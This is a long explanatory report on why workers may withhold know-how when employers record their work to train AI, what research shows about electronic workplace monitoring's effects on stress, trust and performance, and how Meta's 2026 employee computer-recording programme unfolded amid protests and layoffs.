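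Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the general problem in a 1991 mathematical analysis of workers who divide their time between several tasks. A reward for the part of a job that the employer can measure draws effort away from the rest. Suppose the invoice clerks get a bonus of $1 per invoice and nothing extra for settling disputes with suppliers. A clerk who enters 15 invoices an hour earns an extra $15. If an hour of entry is worth $40 to the firm and an hour on disputes recovers $60, each hour moved from disputes to invoices costs the firm $20 in lost value plus the $15 bonus. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat wage can be better than a strong reward for the measurable part.

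### Hiding a faster method

Soldiering is an old name for working slowly on purpose. Frederick Taylor, who developed his stopwatch method partly to stop it, thought most of it was aimed at "keeping their employers ignorant of how fast work can be done". He also blamed employers for it, because many factories paid a piece rate, a fixed sum for each item, and cut the rate when workers earned too much.

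A machinist who makes 10 parts an hour at ten cents each earns a dollar an hour. If he finds a way to make 15, he earns $1.50. If the firm then cuts the rate to seven cents, he earns $1.05 for 15 parts, or 70 cents if he returns to his old pace. Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for what happens when workers hold back effort or know-how because what they reveal will be used to set harder terms for them later.

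Mathewson (1931), in *Restriction of output among unorganized workers*, found that soldiering, or deliberately working slowly, was widespread among workers without unions. The sociologist Donald Roy took a job in a piecework machine shop to study it. His 1952 article, later collected in *Un sociologue à l'usine*, describes two kinds of restriction. On jobs with generous rates, the operators stopped at an unofficial ceiling, the "bogey", because they expected higher earnings to bring a rate cut. On jobs with tight rates, they loafed because no realistic effort would earn them more than their guaranteed hourly pay.

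A machinist could hide a faster method by using it only when nobody was timing him. Hiding one from an interaction log is harder, because the log runs all day and captures the steps as well as the speed. An invoice clerk who has written a formula that fills half the form must either use it on the monitored computer, where the software will detect it, or give up the time it saves.

### The price of a better method

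A simple condition shows when the clerk would reveal the formula. Let b be the reward for revealing it and R the loss if the firm later displaces her, such as months without pay and a worse job afterwards. Let q₁ be the chance of displacement if she reveals the method and q₀ the chance if she conceals it. The loss would come later, so she multiplies it by a discount factor d, slightly below 1. Her expected payoffs are:

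Reveal: b − dq₁R

Conceal: −dq₀R

Revealing is at least as good when b − dq₁R ≥ −dq₀R, which rearranges to:

b ≥ d(q₁ − q₀)R

If R = $30,000, d = 0.95 and the chance of displacement rises from 10% to 30%, the reward must be at least 0.95 × 0.20 × $30,000 = $5,700. An employer who offers a $100 gift card for the best automation idea should expect mostly ideas that don't put anyone's job at risk.

The firm may still find it worth paying. The invoice agent would bring close to a 20-point rise, since it frees 7.25 of the 40 posts. Paying all 40 clerks $5,700 each would cost $228,000, nearly all of the agent's first-year value of $241,600, but the firm would pay only once and the savings would continue.

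The reward needed rises steeply if workers expect deeper cuts. In *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Dan Adika, chief executive of the software company WalkMe, says that employees who pour their knowledge into a shared "company brain" are "putting a sword on your neck", because a manager might then need three people instead of ten. If the chance of displacement rose from 10% to 70%, as in his example, the reward would have to be $17,100.

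The condition ignores that workers share ideas because they like their colleagues or take pride in the work, and that they seldom know the probabilities. It also assumes that only the clerk can reveal the formula.

### Why hiding alone doesn't work

Suppose all 40 clerks know the formula, the software records all of them, and the firm needs only one recording that contains it. If one clerk hides the formula and each of the other 39 independently has a 90% chance of hiding it, the chance that all 39 do is 0.9³⁹, or 1.6%. The firm therefore has a 98.4% chance of learning the formula from someone else. Her chance of displacement if she conceals it, q₀, is 29.7%, almost the same as if she reveals it.

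| Chance that each colleague hides the method | Chance that all 39 do | Reward needed from the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $5,700 |
| 99% | 68% | about $3,850 |
| 90% | 1.6% | about $94 |
| 50% | Practically zero | Less than a cent |

The number of workers who know a method matters as much as their loyalty. If only two colleagues knew the method and each had a 90% chance of hiding it, the reward for revealing it would have to be about $4,600. Three specialists can therefore keep a method hidden when 40 clerks can't.

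In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) prove more generally that when AI systems learn from recordings and one worker's recordings can stand in for another's, each worker gains less by hiding know-how the more the others reveal. Hiding also takes effort, so a worker who expects colleagues to reveal everything may as well do the same. If most of a team hides what it knows, hiding becomes more worthwhile for the rest.

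Output restriction therefore only works as a group norm, which explains why machine-shop workers cared so much about a colleague who went over the bogey. In the laboratory experiment of *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016), people did real work for pay, and the ratchet effect re-emerged once they could communicate. A norm like the one Roy described is probably harder to keep up among office staff who work from home. They can't see whether a colleague is keeping a method back, and they may hesitate to agree to do so over a company chat their employer can read.

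Economists disagree about whether competition stops workers from holding back output. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which workers held back substantially without competition but hardly at all with it, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Second-Hand Workers* (MacLeod and Kanemoto) reaches a similar result in theory, because people have less reason to hide their ability early on if other firms compete for experienced workers. But *Worker cooperation and the ratchet effect* (Carmichael and MacLeod, 2000) concludes that workers in a competitive environment will inevitably restrict output.

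The difference probably lies in what the worker is hiding. A worker who shows ability can take it to a rival employer that will pay for it. But a method can be copied, so once a clerk's formula is in the log, the firm keeps it even if she leaves, and a rival that has recorded its own clerks has no need to hire her. Recorded know-how is closer to a method than to ability, so competition for staff is likely to protect these workers less than the experiments suggest.

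### Are workers holding back from AI systems?

In early 2025, Cullen and her colleagues, economists at Harvard and MIT, ran an experiment with 1,039 employed Americans recruited through Prolific, a paid-survey website. They showed each person one of two short videos about AI at work. The videos were nearly the same, but one explained that developers can train AI on recordings of employees. People who saw that version scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share know-how with their employer, for example by documenting their work or demonstrating it on camera.

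This is evidence of intentions more than of behaviour. Of the five questions behind the index, only one showed a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. An index of slowing down and avoiding monitored systems rose by 19%, which could be due to chance. The researchers call the paper preliminary.

One part of the experiment had real stakes, because all the participants earned money from surveys and AI can now imitate survey-takers. Most agreed to let the researchers train such a system on their answers, and the video reduced agreement by only about 3%. For a longer session to help build the system, those who had seen the video asked for $13 more than the others, a difference that again could be chance. When the researchers reminded people that somebody else might sell their own data for less, the gap shrank to $4. As in the invoice department, workers who think their colleagues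 will give in anyway have less reason to hold out.

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 61 professionals a simulated task from their own field, such as handling an employee's private complaint about a manager. Software turned their answers and reasoning into a reusable skill, and the participants were asked whether they agreed to its reuse. Of those told that human professionals would reuse it, 30 of 31 agreed, compared with 23 of 30 told that AI systems would. Five people in the AI group raised the fear of being replaced, compared with one in the other group.

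The sample is small, and six more agreements would have almost closed the gap. The organisation was also imaginary and nobody was risking a real job, so the experiment may understate reluctance. Even so, three-quarters of the professionals were willing to let an AI system use their knowledge.

Company surveys give more dramatic numbers. The technology consultancy Adaptavist polled 4,000 knowledge workers in Britain, the United States, Germany and Canada, and 35% said they were holding back knowledge to protect their jobs (Workplace Journal, *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds*, 2025). They were mostly holding it back from colleagues, which workers did long before AI, but the survey linked it to fear of AI. Writer, which sells AI agents, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence polled 2,400 people, half of them senior executives. Fortune (2026) reported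 that 29% of employees admitted sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Writer has a commercial interest in that figure, because it can use it to explain to customers why agents disappoint.

Most workers may not feel threatened enough to hide anything. In Gallup's surveys of employed Americans between 2023 and early 2026, usually only 3% to 4% thought it very likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years. Many also don't know how employers can use the records. Before watching the video, only 9.5% of participants in the study by Cullen and colleagues correctly answered all three questions about the role of human work in training AI.

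Workers can also leave know-how unshared without meaning to withhold it. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing knowledge within organisations, says most knowledge goes unshared because people are too busy to write it down or don't know who would want it. A manager who finds gaps in a log should check for these causes before suspecting resistance.

A trial running until July 2027 should provide better evidence, but it has no results yet. In Cullen and Perez-Truglia's *Creating AI Coworkers* (2026), a large consulting firm is inviting about 5,000 employees to train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half of the teams can earn recognition, promotion opportunities and rights they can take with them if they leave. The researchers also ask whether each person's choice would depend on how many similar colleagues take part, which directly tests the argument about hiding alone.

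### What could persuade workers to share

A job guarantee that workers believe is one of several remedies suggested by the condition b ≥ d(q₁ − q₀)R, because it makes q₁ equal to q₀ and the reward can then be zero. The American welding-equipment maker Lincoln Electric guaranteed employment to full-time staff after three years, and in a downturn it cut overtime and temporary workers rather than lay them off, according to Time's *Lincoln Electric*. According to a PBS report, the company keeps cutting its piece rate as productivity improves, yet workers still produce as much as they can. Job security therefore seems to have encouraged effort more than a fixed piece rate would have. Lincoln is an unusual company, though, and tries to hire the hardest workers it can find.

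Carmichael and MacLeod (1993), in *Multiskilling, Technical Change and the Japanese Firm*, similarly argue that large Japanese companies train people in more than one job to assure them that they will not be worse off if somebody's idea makes one of those jobs unnecessary. For the invoice clerks, this would mean learning to handle disputes or payroll before the agent is introduced. The model also splits the workforce into permanent and temporary workers. At Lincoln, temporary workers were among the first to lose their jobs, so a guarantee may partly shift the risk to people who don't have one.

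Sharing the gains rewards the worker for the improvement itself. In Lancashire's cotton mills, workers and employers negotiated lists of standard piece rates, so a spinner who produced more with a new technique kept part of the benefit. *When Piece Rates Work* attributes the lists' survival to community standards and to both sides' interest in limiting competition. An accounts department could similarly give clerks part of the benefit of the 87 minutes a day that the agent would free, as shorter hours or higher pay.

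A firm that pays workers directly for their know-how can buy from whoever asks least, as the table above shows. In the model of Cullen and colleagues, giving each worker the right to sell their own data stops workers hiding what they know, but it can leave all of them worse off because each sale weakens everyone else's position. This is a reason for workers to negotiate as a group. The firm also has to know who contributed what before it can pay them, but some of the professionals in Song's experiment wanted anonymity, while others wanted credit.

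Keeping the record out of appraisals would remove the reason to look busy. In Song's experiment, people in both groups expected such a rule to make them more willing to contribute. But a firm can automate the work of all 40 clerks without knowing which one invented the formula, so a log without names doesn't lower q₁.

### Why a promise is hard to believe

Each of these remedies depends on the employer keeping its word. A commitment is credible if the employer would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, or if the employer has given up the means to break it. Before the recording starts, the firm wants the clerks to show everything and has good reason to promise that nobody will lose a job. Once it has the recordings and a working agent, keeping the promise costs seven salaries, or $492,800 a year. Even if the manager who made the promise is sincere, he or she may leave, or the firm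 may be sold or have a bad year.

If a clerk thinks there is an even chance that the firm will keep its job guarantee, the reward needed is half of $5,700, or $2,850. By the same reckoning, a temporary guarantee that delays the possible loss from next year to three years from now lowers the reward only from $5,700 to $5,144, although the extra time could also help the clerk find another job and so reduce R.

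Cullen and colleagues show that the lack of a believable promise can hurt the employer too. In a simplified version of their model, a firm and its only worker split equally the $100 that her know-how produces in each of two periods. An AI system trained on the first period's recordings could produce $40 without her. In the second period she can bargain only over the $60 she adds, so her wage falls from $50 to $30.

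| Situation | Worker's pay in the two periods | Firm's profit in the two periods |
|---|---|---|
| The firm cannot train AI on the recordings | $50 + $50 = $100 | $50 + $50 = $100 |
| It can, and the worker doesn't know | $50 + $30 = $80 | $50 + $70 = $120 |
| It can, and the worker hides everything | $0 + $50 = $50 | $0 + $50 = $50 |

In the last row she produces nothing in the first period, and the firm expects this and pays nothing. The numbers are exaggerated, because real workers can't hide everything and keep their jobs. Even so, a firm that profits while its staff are unaware of how the recordings may be used could do worse than before once they understand. It would then be better off if it could commit to not using the recordings.

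Workers also have no easy way to check whether the firm has kept such a promise. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens after a support worker corrects an AI system's reply. The firm stores the correction in a log, turns it into a training example, tunes a model on it and later builds a successor from that model. Deleting the logs after 90 days does not change a model that the firm tuned in the second week. Retraining without one person's contributions is expensive, and cheaper ways of removing their influence can damage the model's other abilities and are hard to verify.

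Ekelhart and colleagues propose that systems record, when they store each item, who contributed it, for what purpose, and which later models used it. An auditor could then trace a correction through to the models that learned from it. This would make a broken promise easier to detect, provided someone other than the employer can see the records. Contracts and negotiation would still determine what the firm may do with the know-how.

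A firm could also make its promise harder to break by deleting the recordings as soon as it has a list of tasks, before anyone uses the recordings to train a model. A later manager then couldn't reuse them for another purpose. But the list would still show which work to automate, and the firm would lose the past cases it needs to test how often an agent gets that work right.

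## What does monitoring do to trust, stress and performance?

Recording can change how people feel and work before a firm has automated anything. Employers who buy monitoring software for supervision expect more output and less rule-breaking, while many workers say they feel stressed and distrusted. Researchers have studied both claims since the 1980s, mostly in call centres and laboratories. On average, monitoring is associated with slightly more stress and almost no change in performance, though a few employers have benefited greatly.

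### The average effects

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies of the same question. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 separate samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*. They expressed each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
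|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Rule-breaking and similar behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

A correlation of 0.11 is small. If an employer monitored half of a large workforce, about 54% of the monitored staff would have above-average stress, compared with about 46% of the others. Siegel and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when monitoring lasts for hours a day over many years. That is plausible, but people may get used to being monitored.

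The performance result is discouraging for employers. Assuming that clerks' daily output typically varies by six invoices around the average, a clerk who enters 30 invoices a day would enter only about a third of an invoice more with monitoring, even at the top of the confidence interval.

An earlier meta-analysis by Ravid, White and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), had results slightly more favourable to monitoring. Across 73 samples with 17,512 people, monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with performance on the main tasks of a job and 0.19 with stress. The largest correlation, 0.34, was with workers' feeling that their employer invades their privacy. The study found no reliable effect on satisfaction. In an expanded version published in 2023, the same team no longer found evidence that monitoring improves performance, but the effect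 on stress remained.

The average correlation between monitoring and overall performance is near zero, but Ravid and colleagues estimated that 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.18 and 0.28. Monitoring therefore probably helps performance in some workplaces and harms it in others.

### Where monitoring helped the employer

One of the best experiments took place at an American telephone fundraising company with 16 call centres. Callers earned more for each successful request, which gave them a reason to invent pledges. The company phoned back a share of the donors and deducted false pledges from the callers' incentive pay each week. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analyses what happened when the company changed how often it appeared to check.

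Callers could guess the rate of checking only from their pay deductions. In June 1994 the company cut the checks at 12 centres from 10% of pledges to 5%. At the other four it raised the true rate to 25% but told callers only some of the results, so the apparent rate varied and at times fell to zero. Neither the callers nor their supervisors knew about the experiment.

When checking seemed to stop, suspicious pledges rose by about three for every 100 verified ones, a large increase given an average of two. A pledge counted as suspicious if, for example, the donor denied having made it. At the centre where checks seemed to disappear first, 16 of the 39 callers in a survey sample had more suspicious pledges the following week, but the other 23 did not. According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, callers who responded to the apparent drop in checking tended to see the employer as unfair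 or uncaring. Callers who could easily have found another job did not cheat more than the rest, although economic theory predicts that they would because they had less to lose.

The strongest evidence that monitoring can raise sales comes from *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), a study of 392 restaurants in five American chains that adopted software for detecting theft by waiters. Typically, a waiter would pocket a customer's cash and then cancel the sale. The software sent managers a weekly report of the most blatant cases. Because the vendor's installation schedule determined when each restaurant got the software, the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those still waiting.

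Identifiable theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant, while revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%. The extra revenue is more than 100 times the drop in identifiable theft, so either the software also stopped a lot of theft it couldn't identify, or waiters put more effort into selling. Pierce and colleagues favour extra effort as part of the explanation, because average tips also rose by 0.3 percentage points, from 14.8% of the bill, which suggests better service. Most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour. Waiters with a record of theft were more likely to leave, but they seldom left soon after a report, so they were probably not dismissed.

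Some waiters may have gained more in tips than they lost by stealing less. Existing staff sold $2.02 more per hour, which would bring in about 30 cents in tips at the usual rate, while identifiable theft fell by only 5 or 6 cents an hour. Waiters who had been stealing in ways the software missed could have lost much more. In the 2015 published version, Pierce and colleagues stress that workers' legitimate earnings rose along with the firms'.

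Monitoring may also help with ordinary performance. *The Invisible Eye* reports that employees who had more frequent electronic assessments had better call quality. This finding is a correlation, but it comes from real workplaces and concerns quality, not just speed.

### Where it backfired

Control can make people less willing to do more than they must. In a 2006 laboratory experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, one player chose how much money to give another, who received double that amount. The recipient could set a minimum or leave the choice free. Most players gave less when the recipient set a minimum, and many took it as a sign of distrust. When the minimum was low, recipients who set one ended up worse off. The experiment tested a restriction rather than monitoring, but it shows how an employer can lose more by signalling distrust than it gains from control.

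A 2012 study by Ethan Bernstein of Harvard Business School found that constant observation could lower output in a Chinese mobile-phone factory. Workers on open production lines hid useful shortcuts from managers, who might have treated them as breaches of procedure. When Bernstein had curtains hung around some of the lines, their output rose by roughly 10 to 15%. The workers could still see one another, so they could experiment together without having to explain each attempt to an observer.

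Monitoring can also lead to more rule-breaking. Advisory Board's *Why intensive employee monitoring can actually backfire* (2022) describes two studies by Chase Thiel of the University of Wyoming and four colleagues. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that the monitored ones were more likely to break rules, for instance by stealing or working slowly on purpose (Mellor, 2022, *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off*). Employers might have been monitoring those people because of earlier trouble, so the researchers then ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half of them that they were under surveillance, and that half cheated more. Thiel and colleagues think that people who feel watched take less responsibility for their own conduct.

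This seems to contradict the findings from call centres and restaurants, where closer checking reduced dishonesty. Measurement may explain part of the difference. The studies of rule-breaking in the 2022 meta-analysis relied on reports by employees or their coworkers and covered many kinds of misconduct, while Nagin and Pierce each used company records of one kind of misconduct. A waiter who stops stealing drinks money because software would catch it might still take longer breaks.

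### What separates the two

The fundraising company and the restaurant chains were looking for a specific kind of dishonesty, and they had good evidence of it in a donor's answer or a sales record. The fundraising company's penalties were also limited, as it generally did no more than deduct the false pledges. A pause in a keystroke record is much weaker evidence, and a clerk who has to explain one may reasonably feel accused.

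The pay system also mattered. Waiters could replace lost income by selling more, which benefited the restaurant. A clerk on a fixed salary has no such reason to respond to monitoring by working harder.

The explanation an employer gives for monitoring also seems to matter. Ravid and colleagues grouped studies by the purpose participants were given, and the table shows the average correlations for three of the groups. An asterisk marks a correlation that could easily be zero.

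| Stated purpose | Attitudes to work | Performance on main tasks | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal, preventing losses or profit | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Administration or safety | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.16* |
| None given | −0.27* | −0.05* | 0.19 |

People disliked monitoring for appraisal more than monitoring for administration or safety, but the stress figures are nearly the same in every row. The attitude result for administration or safety comes from only three studies.

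Being open about monitoring has a clearer link to attitudes. Ravid and colleagues use "transparency" to mean that workers know what the employer collects and why, although Bernstein's *Making Transparency Transparent* lists monitoring itself as one of the word's meanings. Transparency in Ravid and colleagues' sense correlated with better attitudes (0.24) and more strongly with higher satisfaction (0.38). Giving workers some control over how and when they are monitored also correlated with better attitudes (0.24). More invasive monitoring correlated with worse attitudes (−0.17) and worse performance (−0.22).

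Thiel told Cowboy State Daily (*Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires*, 2022) that most people in the research reacted negatively to monitoring, particularly when employers used it to punish workers. Thiel also said that some employees may think it fairer because it catches people who don't do their share.

Trust also depends on whether people or algorithms make decisions from the data. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 73 samples with 24,578 people and found that leaving personnel decisions to algorithms was associated with lower trust and a weaker sense of fairness. The effect's size depended on how much the algorithm decided. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025) surveyed 435 European online workers in three rounds and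 found that trust, privacy concerns and fairness all influenced whether people complied with the surveillance.

However, these conditions haven't always made a difference in real firms. *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, by Siegel, König and Jörg, uses 391 questionnaires from industrial workers in 29 German organisations. It counts how many of 15 monitoring techniques each worker reported, such as recording which activity a worker performs and when. In organisations where workers reported one more technique on average, stress scores were 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale, but satisfaction and engagement were not clearly different.

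Neither the perceived purpose of the monitoring nor a supervisor who invited staff to take part in decisions weakened its link with stress. Nor did an influential works council, an elected employee body with legal rights over some management decisions. Organisations with a works council used about as many monitoring techniques as those without (5.8 compared with 5.6), and their workers were more likely to see monitoring as control. A council may make workers more alert to what the employer is doing.

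With only 29 organisations, the survey could have missed a moderate effect. German law also restricts monitoring everywhere, so a good supervisor or works council may have less to improve. Siegel concluded in an earlier dissertation that the purpose of monitoring does affect how workers see it, so the later result is surprising, though it came from people with real jobs to protect.

### Monitoring or worse jobs?

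Employers can reply that these stress figures don't prove much, because monitored workers may already have worse jobs. Siegel and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that simple, repetitive work is the easiest to monitor. Such work also gives people less freedom, which can be stressful even without monitoring.

Suppose a firm has equal numbers of people in dull jobs, where stress averages 3 on a five-point scale, and in varied jobs, where it averages 2. It monitors 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Even if monitoring has no effect on stress, the monitored staff will average 2.8 and the others 2.2.

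The 2022 meta-analysis partly supports this objection. In the 13 laboratory samples, where researchers usually decided who was monitored, the correlation with stress was 0.00. In the 21 field samples, where nearly all the studies compared existing groups or relied on surveys, it was 0.16. Siegel and colleagues take this as a sign that laboratory studies underestimate the effect. In one laboratory study, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is very different from being monitored for years in a paid job. But the same gap would appear if monitoring were harmless and employers used it mainly in jobs that were already stressful.

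The meta-analysis also found a higher correlation between monitoring and stress when the monitoring system gave feedback (0.27) than when it did not (−0.02). This gap may again mostly reflect the difference between laboratory and field, because all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces.

Workers' own accounts point to monitoring as a cause of stress. The pharmacist Lannie Duong, whose employer timed her calls and appointments, told the Associated Press that she felt "not trusted, not appreciated, almost completely hopeless". She went on medical leave and says her employer then ended her employment. She was also under pressure to spend less time with each patient, so the timing was only part of what made her job hard. In the American Psychological Association's 2023 survey of US workers, people who knew that their employer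 monitored them were more likely than others to feel tense or stressed at work, but this may be because monitored jobs are worse in other ways.

The evidence on whether monitoring makes employees leave is thinner. Ethical Systems' research summary *Workplace Surveillance* warns that heavy monitoring may put off job applicants and increase staff turnover. It cites a 2017 study in which the usual justifications for heavy monitoring did not improve people's view of the company's ethics. Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of −0.10 between monitoring and commitment to the employer, which is related to wanting to stay, but the confidence interval ran from −0.37 to 0.18.

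A staggered introduction like the one in the restaurants would be a good way to settle the question. If employers measured stress as well as sales, researchers could see whether the same people in the same jobs became more stressed after the software arrived.

### When the threat is to the job

Most of this research concerns monitoring used to judge how well people work. Ravid's "administration or safety" category is the closest to monitoring that looks for tasks to automate, because it includes filming a job to understand how it is done. But it also includes police body cameras, and a person filmed for an ordinary job analysis need not fear that software will take over the work. Siegel and colleagues listed layoffs among the consequences of monitoring that researchers had neglected.

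Findings about performance probably carry over least to monitoring for automation. Monitoring for appraisal can motivate people because better work earns a better rating. If a firm records 40 clerks to build an invoice agent, entering invoices faster does not protect a clerk's job, and a particularly efficient method may even improve the agent. The recording might still discourage time-wasting if clerks suspect that managers will look at individual logs, but then the firm is using it for appraisal too.

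Monitoring to find tasks for automation could be more or less stressful than ordinary monitoring. If no manager uses the log for ratings, it adds no targets, which are one likely source of stress under ordinary monitoring. But clerks have little control over whether their work is automated, whereas they can try to avoid a bad rating by working better. In the American Psychological Association's survey, people who worried that AI would make their duties obsolete were more likely to feel stressed at work.

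The finding about openness is the hardest to apply. Openness was associated with better attitudes in the earlier studies, but an honest explanation of task mining may include telling staff that some jobs will go. In the experiment by Cullen and colleagues, a video giving this kind of honest explanation made people less willing to share what they know. Hiding the purpose is also risky because staff may find out, and at Meta many protested once they knew what the recordings were for. Explaining task mining is much easier for an employer that can truthfully say nobody will lose their job.

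A firm with enough staff could test this by randomly assigning teams to work as before, to be recorded for task mining, or to be recorded with a written job guarantee. If stress rose in the second group but not the third, that would suggest the cause was the threat of job loss rather than the recording itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on stress as small as the 2022 average, the firm would need about 320 people in each group, and more if members of a team influence one another. The 40 invoice clerks would be far too few. The firm would also have to follow everyone until after it introduced the agents, because staff who feel calm while being recorded may feel differently once they see what the recording was for.

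## What happened when Meta recorded its employees' computer use?

On 21 April 2026, Meta told its American employees that it was installing software to record how they used their work computers. The Model Capability Initiative, or MCI, would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related programs and websites and take occasional snapshots of the screen, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters story. Meta suspended the programme two months later, after staff protests and a data exposure. Much of what is publicly known comes from leaked documents and from employees who spoke anonymously.

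### What Meta wanted

According to the launch memo, Meta's AI models did poorly at parts of computer use that people find easy, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Recordings would show the models how people do these things, and employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance, and that safeguards protected "sensitive content". He did not specify which kinds of data the software would leave out.

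In another memo that week, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, described a much larger aim, a company in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct, review and help them improve. He wrote that the agents would identify where a person had felt the need to intervene, and do better the next time. Stone confirmed that the MCI recordings would be among the inputs.

These two aims require different data. A model can learn to operate a dropdown menu from a click and a picture of the screen. To do an employee's work, it also has to learn which option to choose, which usually depends on the contents of the employee's emails and documents. Employees had little reason to fear for their jobs if they relied on the launch memo, but good reason to if they relied on Bosworth's.

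Meta also had reasons to record its own staff instead of buying data. Platformer quotes Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta in 2025 to lead its superintelligence team, as saying in 2024 that a lack of data was the biggest obstacle to many of the abilities developers wanted. In a leaked recording of a staff meeting, a speaker who appears to be chief executive Mark Zuckerberg says that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things" and suggests that Meta's engineers provide better examples than outside contractors. NDTV could not verify the audio, but Quartz (2026) reports that Zuckerberg made much the same argument when defending the programme at an all-hands meeting.

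Recording its own staff was also cheap for Meta, which was already paying for their hours. Professionals hired to teach AI models typically earn $20 to $200 an hour, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), citing the CBS programme 60 Minutes. At those rates, 40 hours from each of 1,000 people would cost between $800,000 and $8 million. The comparison is rough, because hired trainers write tasks and grade answers rather than do ordinary office work.

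### No opt-out, and layoffs the same week

Employees immediately asked how Meta would avoid capturing their health or financial information, particularly since the software could observe their activity in Gmail. Bosworth replied that anyone with concerns might do best not to check personal email on a work computer. An employee who asked about opting out was told, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". When asked what privacy review the project had gone through, Bosworth said "the usual kind".

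Two days after the launch, Meta confirmed that it would lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. It described the cuts as part of a push for efficiency while it spent heavily on AI infrastructure.

The recordings almost certainly didn't cause these layoffs. Reuters had already reported the plan when the recording began, and Meta sent out the notices 29 days after that, on 20 May. Four weeks of data are very unlikely to have produced agents able to replace 8,000 people. But during those weeks, Meta was asking employees to help train agents when one in ten of them was about to be laid off and nobody knew which ones.

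Meta told another 7,000 employees that it was moving them to AI projects, according to *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Four employees said one new team of around 2,000 people would use the recordings to create AI tools. Those Meta chose had to join, and some workers called it a "Draft". Meta said those who joined would be safe from that round of layoffs, a guarantee it did not give to everyone whose work it recorded.

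### What the software collected

The programme was more extensive than employees had first understood. Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported on 29 May that MCI was collecting data from more than 200 applications and websites. Some employees complained that it used up their monthly home internet allowance within days. Meta acknowledged in a question-and-answer document that the software would capture the contents of emails and direct messages that US staff received, wherever the sender was.

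One employee analysed MCI's log files using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and posted the results internally. According to the analysis, which other employees replicated, Meta had attached MCI to its existing data-security software. This gave MCI access to code changes, web addresses, the times when computers slept and woke, and anything people copied and pasted. MCI stored this data unencrypted. The employee wrote that this much data could support "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job".

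Dave Arnold, a Meta spokesperson, called the post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not address its specific claims. The post later disappeared, and Arnold declined to say whether Meta had removed it. He also said the programme focused on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens.

The disputed details matter because copied text and web addresses connect one step of a task to the next. In the invoice clerk's log, the copied amount links the PDF to the spreadsheet. If the employee's analysis was right, Meta was collecting data suited to Bosworth's larger aim as well as to teaching models about dropdown menus. Meta could also have used the data to rank tasks for automation, but there is no evidence that it did.

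Meta did not install MCI on computers in Europe. *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026) attributes this to EU privacy law, which does not permit such monitoring. MCI could still capture messages that European employees sent to American colleagues. Meta told the Irish data-protection regulator that neither European employees' data nor screen content was part of the tool's "primary purpose". Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, thought that even this indirect capture could break European rules.

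Meta's document also stated that MCI would separate the data from identifying information, so nobody could look up or delete one person's records. This gives some protection because a manager could not search for an employee's name, but an employee who objected later could not have old recordings removed. A private conversation can also identify the people in it even after software has removed their names.

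### The protest and the June concession

Employees put up flyers in Meta's offices with a link to a petition against the programme. The petition had more than 1,000 signatures by 20 May, more than 1,500 by early June and more than 1,800 by September. Meta employees in Britain began a union drive, according to The Next Web (2026).

Employees worried that the software could record passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), and some feared that Meta would use the data to build systems that could replace them. Staff also complained that the software drained their laptop batteries. One employee told the BBC that the monitoring felt "very dystopian", especially with more layoffs expected, according to Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*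 (2026).

The petition's 1,800 signatures equal about 2.3% of the 78,000 people Meta employed before the layoffs. That probably understates the opposition, because signing a petition against the chief executive's project is risky when layoffs are coming. A post by the software engineer Mack Ward urging colleagues to sign received more than 2,000 likes. These figures don't show that most employees objected, and there seems to be no independent survey of Meta's staff on the programme.

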